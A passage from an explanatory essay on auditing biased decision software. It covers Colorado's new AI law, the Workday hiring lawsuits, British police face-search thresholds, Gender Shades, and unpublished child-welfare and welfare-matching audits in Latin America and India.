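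Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the law, sets out the main duties. Developers must tell deployers about a system's limits and the kinds of data they trained it on. Deployers must tell people that the system is in use and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

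These rights help someone whose record contains a mistake, but they are a poor way to find bias against a group. A rejected applicant who gets an explanation sees only one decision, while the bias may show up only across thousands. Human reviewers don't reliably correct for a biased score either, as the hospital's doctors showed.

Enforcement of the Colorado law will probably be lenient at first. Individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Business groups want more certainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

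Illinois's human rights law addresses bias more directly than New York City's audit law. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The federal retreat

Disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, treats unjustified adverse impact as discrimination even if nobody intended it. Most complaints about biased software rely on this theory, since few employers intend to build a tool that rejects Black applicants. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

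A memo can't repeal the rule, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. But the retreat weakens Local Law 144, which sets no limit on bias. Wright and colleagues describe the law as relying on publicity, on job seekers avoiding biased employers, and on the threat of action by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. With that threat mostly gone, publishing a bad audit is less risky than it was in 2023, though the audit is also less likely to lead to a correction, and the risk of private lawsuits still gives employers a reason to withhold it.

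### The Workday lawsuits

The most important of these private cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The suit alleges discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants, which Workday denies. A New York audit need not examine bias against older or disabled applicants.

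A long run of rejections proves little on its own, but the case is valuable because it can lead to disclosure. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. Mobley's lawyers can seek results from Workday broken down by age and employer, along with any internal tests for bias.

In 2024 the court held that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, so the suit against Workday could proceed. This matters for correction because the vendor controls the model. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Neither ruling means that Workday's software is biased. A separate suit against another vendor, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an applicant's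 score counts as a consumer report, like a credit report. If it does, applicants could gain the right to see their scores and dispute errors in them.

The lawsuit may not make the evidence public, because judges often let companies keep commercial data confidential, and a settlement could end the case before an expert's analysis is read out. The age claims also face an earlier obstacle. About 15,000 people have joined them in a collective action, and in November 2026 Workday asked the court to split it into individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Thousands of people can share the cost of a statistical study of the software, but hardly any single applicant could pay for one.

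## British police face search: a correction made and reversed

New York City requires employers to check for bias but lets them keep using a biased tool. British police chiefs went further in 2024, making the settings of their face-search software stricter after a laboratory found that it produced false matches more often for Black and Asian people than for White people. The change removed most of the difference, but the chiefs reversed it the next month because searches were producing fewer leads.

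### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The Police National Database pools the records of all 43 police forces in England and Wales and several others. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings, officers can search about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. To identify someone, an officer uploads a picture, called the probe, often from a security camera, a doorbell or social media. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for the stored photographs and gives each photograph a similarity score. It then lists the photographs that score above a threshold, closest first.

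A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. Under police rules a match is intelligence, not evidence, so the officer must find something else that points to the same person before acting.

The threshold matters most when the person in the probe is not in the database. The 19 million photographs will nearly always include somebody who looks similar, and the threshold determines whether police see that person's face. Raising it shows investigators fewer innocent people but also hides some correct matches, especially if the probe is blurred.

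Police ran about 20,000 of these searches in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after the Home Office upgraded the software, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Police inspectors' figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) show 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, for the Home Office. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Their pictures included custody-style portraits, ordinary photographs and selfies. The laboratory hid one portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, called fillers, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and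 White women and men.

The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database, and the hit rate is the share of these that returned the portrait. It ran another 3,914 searches without the portrait, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it ranked faces very well for every group. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold to the scores.

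| Group | Hit rate at 0.9 | Hit rate at 0.8 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

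At a setting of 0.8, a search for a woman who was not in the database returned somebody about one time in ten if she was Black and one time in a thousand if she was White. The press reported a hundredfold difference, which is right for that setting. At 0.7 the ratio is only about five to one, yet far more Black women get a false match, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a setting does. The one-in-ten figure comes from only 60 volunteers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. Even the lower end is far above the rate for White women.

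A false positive directly harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the still unidentified person in the probe. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.7, assuming the probes had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1 per cent of those arrests but were 9 per cent of the top false matches. White men were 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of the false matches. Part of this gap comes from the test database, where Black women were a sixth of the photographs, which is surely more than in the real one.

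The size of the test database matters too. Suppose a probe has a 1 per cent chance of a false match among 180,000 photographs. The national database is about 105 times as large, and if each further batch of 180,000 carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1-(1-0.01)^{105} \approx 65\%.$$

Real faces don't follow so simple a pattern, and a blurred probe may not resemble anyone closely enough to pass the threshold. But the laboratory's rates could well understate those for a search of 19 million photographs at the same setting.

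### What the stricter setting changed

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed more correct matches. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of White volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers, down from about 99 per cent of each group at 0.8. Raising the threshold removed the disparity in false positives but created one in correct matches, a milder version of the conflict between fairness measures in Amsterdam.

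The two disparities do different kinds of harm. When the software misses a Black suspect, that suspect benefits, but the victim of the crime and anyone the suspect harms later are worse off. Police also use face search to identify missing or dead people, and a miss there harms the person's family. A false match, however, can bring police to the door of someone who had nothing to do with the crime. If the aim is to protect innocent people from unequal suspicion, 0.9 was clearly the fairer setting.

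The laboratory also tested an intermediate setting of 0.85, at which the software found about 97 per cent of both Black and White volunteers and 99 per cent of Asian ones. False positives fell to 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women, and the remaining differences between groups were not statistically significant. With good photographs, at least, police could avoid both a large bias and a large loss of matches.

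### One month at the higher threshold

The Home Office had reason to expect a problem before this test. In its own tests in 2022, the upgraded software had returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but gave more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported these results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that drew on internal police documents.

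According to these documents, police chiefs learned of the laboratory's results in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The documents acknowledge that this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

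The fall from 56 to 14 per cent in searches returning a candidate is the main evidence that the correction lost police too many leads, but it is ambiguous because it includes wrong candidates as well as right ones. The actual thresholds are secret, but if the council raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and every candidate was a correct match from a photograph as clear as the laboratory's, the share would have fallen only to about 52 per cent. The fall to 14 means that many of the lost candidates were wrong, or that real probe photographs are so much worse than the test pictures that correct matches score lower. Both are probably true, so police probably lost some real leads but were also spared some wasted work.

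Police could have run the same probes at both settings and counted how many of the extra candidates investigators later confirmed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did this before reversing the change.

The public did not learn of this for more than a year. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in a written answer to Parliament (*Police*, 2026) that the department received the first findings in March 2024, ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had heard about the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the department and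 the police.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell reporters which threshold police now use, but the Home Office's summary suggests that it is low. According to the summary, the software at the police setting finds the right person, if present, in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false-positive rate for Black women was 10 per cent or more. The inspectors' figures also suggest a low threshold. In the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of searches returned a possible match, compared with 14 per cent in the month when police used the stricter setting.

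### Lost leads against human checks

The police argue that face search catches dangerous people and that people are also harmed when a threshold hides correct matches. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted to 79 burglaries after a search identified him, and an assault in a woman's home where police had a name within ten minutes. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said that the decision to reverse the correction "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public.

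They also argue that the software makes no decisions. An operator and an investigator both look at every candidate, and the police reissued their training and guidance after the bias came to light. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database.

That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person can come under suspicion and answer police questions without being arrested, and nobody knows how often this has happened after a false match. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Pete Fussey, an academic who once reviewed the London police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

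Human reviewers also have a harder task than the police acknowledge, because the software picks every false candidate for looking like the suspect. Psychologists have also found that people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. The laboratory did not test human review, so no error rate exists for the software and its reviewers together.

Even if reviewers were equally careful with every group, the imbalance would remain. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for White women, none of whom are in the database. At 0.8, the software returns candidates in about 99 of the searches for Black women and one of those for White women. If reviewers wrongly accept one candidate list in 20, they make about five mistakes per 1,000 searches for Black women and one per 20,000 for White women. Review cuts mistakes by 95 per cent in both groups,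 so the ratio between them stays the same. To remove the bias, reviewers would have to be much stricter with candidates from the groups the software gets wrong most often, and the existing rules they are reminded of don't require that.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which published its report on 11 November 2026, to examine whether the safeguards worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the official name for this type of search.) Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily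 on RFR results" and took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. A person whose photograph is kept unlawfully can be falsely matched for as long as it stays in the database.

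These findings weaken the case for the 2024 reversal, which rested on the promise that human checks would catch the software's errors. They don't show that the checks usually fail, because the reported findings give no rate, and "a small number of cases" may be a very small share of nearly 300,000 searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the same inspection body had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" face search, so it was not hostile to the technology. The ICO's audits of police forces in 2026 found similar gaps in training and senior oversight, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

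### Gender Shades and the companies that retrained

An earlier audit of face software had a very different result. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin shade. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the services misclassified about 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

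All three companies released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

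The two newcomers did about as badly as the original three had before anyone named them in public. This suggests that publicity prompted the repairs, rather than a general improvement across the industry, though five companies are too few to prove it. The original three knew which test they would face, so some of their improvement may be specific to pictures like those in the test. The error rates also don't measure how accurate police searches are, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding one face among millions.

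These companies sold their software as an online service, so each could retrain a model once and give every customer the new version. Police forces search with an installed product, which does not change until they install another version. IDEMIA Public Security (2025), a rival supplier, presents this as a strength in a position paper on its own products, because algorithms that stay the same after release should perform in use as they did in tests. The point is fair, since the laboratory's measurements of the police software stayed accurate for as long as police used that version, whereas an audit of a rented language model can be out of date within months.

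The drawback is that faults remain too. The police software is a version from about 2020, which went into service with the 2021 upgrade. British police searches could not benefit from anything Cognitec or its competitors have since learned about reducing bias until the Home Office bought and installed newer software. Installing it is a large job. Each algorithm encodes faces differently, so the new one must process all 19 million photographs again. Its scores also run on a different scale, so police need a new threshold.

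Splitting responsibility between the Home Office and police forces made the delay easier. The Home Office provides the system, as Jones explained in an earlier answer (Jones (2025), in *Police*), and the forces that use it must meet the legal duty to consider equality. The Home Office could replace the algorithm but left the forces to set the threshold, which was all they could change.

### The replacement

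The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory tested on the same volunteers. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores found everyone and produced no false matches.

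Outside that range, differences reappear but are much smaller than the old software's. The table compares the two at settings that produce roughly the same number of false positives overall.

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, everyone | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
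| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

At this setting, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups for the Idemia algorithm. A threshold only selects one of the trade-offs an algorithm offers, while a better algorithm improves those trade-offs. This is the best argument for replacing the software rather than treating the threshold as a permanent fix.

A perfect score on 401 people is still limited evidence. The test found no false matches among 60 Black women, but the true share who would be falsely matched in a database of that size could be as high as about 5 per cent. The test pictures were generally sharp and well posed, and the laboratory warns that the quality of real probes may require a different threshold. Blurred pictures would lower the scores of correct matches, and a database 105 times as large would probably raise the highest score between strangers.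 Together these could eliminate the range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no mistakes. If that happens, police will again face the choice they faced in 2024, though with a smaller bias.

It is unclear whether any force is using the new algorithm yet. In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to test it early in 2026. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that they would test it "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about a rollout. The government has committed £26 million to the new national system. The inspectors found continuing bias, which suggests that police were still searching with the old software during the inspection.

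The Home Office also has not taken over the decision that police reversed. Jones said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, on behalf of the police council, and that the department issues no guidance on it. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the department promises to monitor the new service for fairness but treats later changes to its settings as a matter for the police.

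On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), an independent body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards required police to publish the threshold, and to report hit rates and false matches by group whenever they changed it, a reversal like the one in 2024 could not stay hidden for a year. Until Parliament passes the law, police can lower the threshold on the new system without announcing it, as they did on the old one.

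## Child-welfare scoring in Latin America: an audit never published

In 2019 and 2020, the auditing firm Eticas examined a Latin American system that scores children. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarised the findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a publication of the firm's non-profit arm, without naming the country.

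### A monthly list of children

The model is supposed to estimate each child's risk of having their rights violated, for example through abuse or neglect. It scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables from seven official sources, including school, criminal and child protection records. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for the highest-scoring 5 per cent of children. Eticas worked for the ministry in charge, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. It got broad access to the data in return for confidentiality.

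The country is almost certainly Chile. For *The Child Alert System* (2021), a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Valderrama obtained the Chilean developers' final report through a transparency request. The report describes a dataset of the same size, also with 280 variables from seven sources. Chilean officials told Valderrama that Eticas had been hired to look for bias, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Galdon Clavell and Magaard also mention an academic centre on another continent, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics, at a New Zealand university, lists the Chilean model among its projects (*Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*). Eticas has not confirmed the match. If the match is right, outsiders can compare some of the findings with the developers' own figures, but they still cannot check the audit.

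In Chile, case managers contact families on the list and offer help, which the families can refuse. The offices also use alerts from health programmes and local professionals, but in November 2020 the model had identified about 57 per cent of the children they were helping. The consent form for families did not mention risk scores.

### Separation as a measure of harm

No database records every violation of a child's rights, so the developers needed a substitute label. They tested five and chose separation, which is a child's entry into a protection programme away from the family. According to Eticas, they chose it because the model could predict it best. Like cost in the hospital score, separation is an imperfect measure of need, because many abused children stay with their families when programmes are full, a judge decides against separation or the agency never hears of them.

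The Chilean developers also checked what share of the children who died in the following two years had scored in the top 5 per cent. Valderrama reports shares of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on age. For four- and five-year-olds the share was 4.8 per cent, no better than picking children at random. The deaths were from all causes, including illnesses that no social worker could have prevented, but the result is still a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of danger.

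### Why a rare outcome undermines accuracy claims

About 3 in every 1,000 children in the audited data were later separated from their families. The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later separated had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. This figure measures ranking across all possible thresholds, so caseworkers cannot use it to work out how many mistakes to expect at the threshold they use. Eticas found that, at that threshold, the model missed 27 per cent of the children who were later separated.

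The table applies these rates to 100,000 children.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 5 per cent) | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 219 of the 5,000 flagged children, or about one in 23, are later separated. That is far better than chance, since a random 5,000 would include about 15. But the model classifies 95.1 per cent of all the children correctly, while a rule that never flagged anyone would classify about 99.7 per cent correctly.

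Few of the model's flags are correct because separation is rare. The model flags 73 per cent of the children who are later separated and 4.8 per cent of the others. If 30 per cent of children were later separated and these two rates stayed the same, 87 per cent of the flags would be correct instead of 4.4 per cent.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94. This is not quite right, because the measure compares pairs of children and does not depend on how many were separated and how many were not. It can stay at 0.94 while the share of flags that are correct falls sharply. They are still right to advise telling caseworkers the detection rate, since someone who hears "94 per cent accurate" may wrongly dismiss concerns about a child without a flag. Caseworkers also need to know that most flags will not be followed by a separation, but the paper does not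 report the share that are.

A flagged child who stays with the family may still need help, and the Chilean developers argued that false alarms do little harm when the help is voluntary. Valderrama objects that families who never asked for help may find the contact invasive, and that the contact could cause new conflict at home.

The developers' figures support Eticas on the basic measurements. For the model version trained on all ages, they reported areas under the curve of 0.92 to 0.95 and detection rates of 69 to 78 per cent, depending on the child's age.

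### Poverty and past contact with the authorities

Eticas found that scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. The firm had publicly predicted this when the government announced the system, so it had a position to defend. The paper also gives no figures for income or education. But the Chilean developers had found something similar. In poorer households, their model was better at identifying children who would be separated from their families, which the developers attributed to those households' greater contact with public services. A richer family can mistreat a child and leave few records in government databases.

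The tool might be more exactly described as a detector of past contact with child protection. When the Chilean developers left out the variables from the child protection agency, the detection rate for children under four fell from 69 to 40 per cent. In Eticas's audit, children with a relative who had been through the agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. Such a history may be a real sign of danger, but it can also reinforce itself, because a family the agency already knows gets more attention and therefore more records.

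The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, yet the model still rated indigenous children high-risk more often than others, by a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78. Neighbourhood, schooling and income can provide much of the same information. Leaving the variable out also made the gap harder to monitor, so Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for testing only.

By contrast, the model rated children with national citizenship high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so the databases probably contain less about them. The Chilean developers replaced missing values with zeros, which can make a child with few records appear to have few problems, although they added markers for some missing sources.

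The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk rating, while having information about the father was associated with a lower chance. Valderrama traces the imbalance partly to a public programme for pregnancy and early childhood, which collects more data on mothers.

All these ratios compare how often the model flags each group, not how often it is wrong. If the authorities separate indigenous children more often, the model may be accurately predicting an unequal practice. Checking this would require error rates for each group, which the paper does not give but the unpublished report may contain.

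### Children missing from the training data

The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the model still scored them. In Chile, the developers set the age limit because they followed each child for two years and the child protection agency deals only with people under 18. They assumed that older teenagers faced similar risks to 14- and 15-year-olds and recommended using the same model for both.

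That is a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard exaggerate when they say the model "never saw anyone like them". The children without parental information are a bigger worry, because no similar group could stand in for them and a missing parent may itself be a sign of trouble.

Eticas also objected that the model gave heavy weight to very rare variables, such as substance abuse by the mother, recorded for 0.3 per cent of children. It recommended handling these cases with separate rules. In a dataset of 3.9 million, 0.3 per cent is nearly 12,000 children, so rarity alone is a weak objection to that variable. Under-recording is probably the greater problem. The objection about rarity is stronger for mental disability in the mother, which hardly appeared in the data.

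Eticas does not know whether the ministry acted on any of its recommendations. In Chile, officials told Valderrama that improving the model was not a priority, for budget reasons. They also refused to release the age, sex or migrant status of the children on the lists, saying this might identify individuals.

### Robot Laura: an audit that readers can check

By contrast, Eticas's audit of Robot Laura is public in full. Robot Laura warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient's condition may be getting worse. It uses vital signs from a 24-hour period, along with details such as age and ward, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. The audit, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), analysed 2,874 records from one hospital.

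The system predicted death for 31.2 per cent of men and 26.2 per cent of women, but only 17.4 per cent of men and 12.3 per cent of women died. Because it overestimated risk overall, it missed only 5 to 6 per cent of deaths. The most prominent finding on bias was that it underestimated the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff. The audit includes the underlying counts, so readers can see the evidence for this finding.

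| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 217 | 143 |
| Deaths | 12 | 20 |
| Deaths the system missed | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Warnings | 28 | 28 |
| Warnings followed by death | 11 (39%) | 19 (68%) |

The difference in missed deaths comes from one death in each group. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the system missed 4 of 52 deaths in women and 2 of 60 in men, which is slightly better evidence but still very little. The share of correct warnings was lower for young women, which means that more of their warnings were false alarms. The audit wrongly treats this as a sign that the system underestimates their risk.

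The rarity problem again explains most of that gap. Among young patients who survived, the system gave false warnings for 8 per cent of the women and 7 per cent of the men. But a smaller share of the women died, so a smaller share of the warnings about women were correct. The published figures therefore only weakly support the recommendation to tell staff that the system underestimates young women's risk. Outsiders cannot check the child-welfare audit for similar mistakes because it was never published.

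Eticas completed a third audit in the region in 2020 and 2021, of a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies. The audit covered the records of more than 25,000 people and is also unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe its scope but give no measurements.

### Refused files and an unaffordable product in Telangana

Outside auditors may not get far enough to produce a report that someone could suppress. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link government databases and decide who qualifies for welfare. Its software compares names, addresses and other details, scores how likely two records are to belong to the same person, and treats pairs that score above a threshold as matches. A false match can make a family appear to own somebody else's property. Al Jazeera reported on a woman denied subsidised food because the system wrongly listed her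 family as owning a car. A senior state official replied that the earlier in-person checks had been opaque and had led to corruption.

Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system. Officials had refused information requests, saying that a private company, Posidex, had rights over the code and data. Amnesty so planned to buy access to the company's general matching product, feed it invented records containing known duplicates, and check whether its mistakes affected some groups more than others. The price was too high, and the researchers might also have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even a successful test would have covered only the general product, not the version Telangana uses.

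Amnesty observes that nearly all successful outside audits have examined technology that a public agency built or owned. Even a legal right to information may not be enough. A reporter investigating Indian welfare algorithms told the Pulitzer Center that the files never arrived, even after an appeal authority ordered their release.

### Fewer than twenty in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published evaluations in the Global South, or roughly ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. By the Global South they mean Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

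To count as an audit, an assessment must be independent and must examine the training data, behaviour or impacts of a system that is in use or nearly so. Journalism, advocacy and reviews of a country's readiness for AI do not count. Audits commissioned by the system's owner or funder are included, as are those by unconnected outsiders.

The total depends heavily on what counts as one case. The paper names only about six published audits, including a university study of a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. But Eticas has done thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific, and GobLab, a laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has assessed more than a dozen public models. Counted one by one, these would exceed twenty. Audits are still scarce by any reasonable count, especially as the authors found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast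 Asia or the Caribbean.

### Is money the main obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits more on a lack of money than a lack of skill, and want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, so both would benefit from such a rule. Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclose these interests. They say that all their work in these regions was cheap, but give no prices.

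Chile offers some independent evidence that local auditing skill exists. Its finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, describes how a benefits agency worked with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez to measure bias in a predictive model. There is plenty of such work to do, since Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) cites a count of 117 algorithms in the Chilean state. But the pool of experts may be small. The university's GobLab also helped to build the Child Alert model, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2022), so Chile could not use its best-known assessors for an independent audit of that system. Chile is also one of the better-equipped countries in the region, so its example is weak evidence about places where no audits have appeared.

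The child-welfare case fits the funding argument poorly. A funder prompted the audit, and the auditors had the skills and the data, yet the public learned nothing for six years. If the country is Chile, the IDB financed both this audit and the one of Robot Laura, but only the Robot Laura audit is public. In Telangana, more money would have paid for a test of the general product but not for access to the government's files. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) lists as obstacles both secrecy about how governments use these systems and the difficulty of reaching the people affected, and money helps more with reaching people than with overcoming secrecy.

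Secrecy persists in Chile too. The country's transparency watchdog, the Consejo para la Transparencia, sent information requests to 18 public bodies for its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), and six failed to meet their obligations. Of ten others that had set up a web page to disclose their algorithms, only three had published anything about them.

A legal order can get a system examined when money or a polite request would not. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups challenged a face recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

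The paper's proposal is better than its diagnosis, because it would also have funders guarantee publication by contract before anyone knows the findings. The pymetrics researchers had such a clause and could publish unfavourable results. Chile could add one to its standard terms for buying AI systems, which since 2022 have let a public body request an independent audit for discrimination but do not make the audit compulsory.
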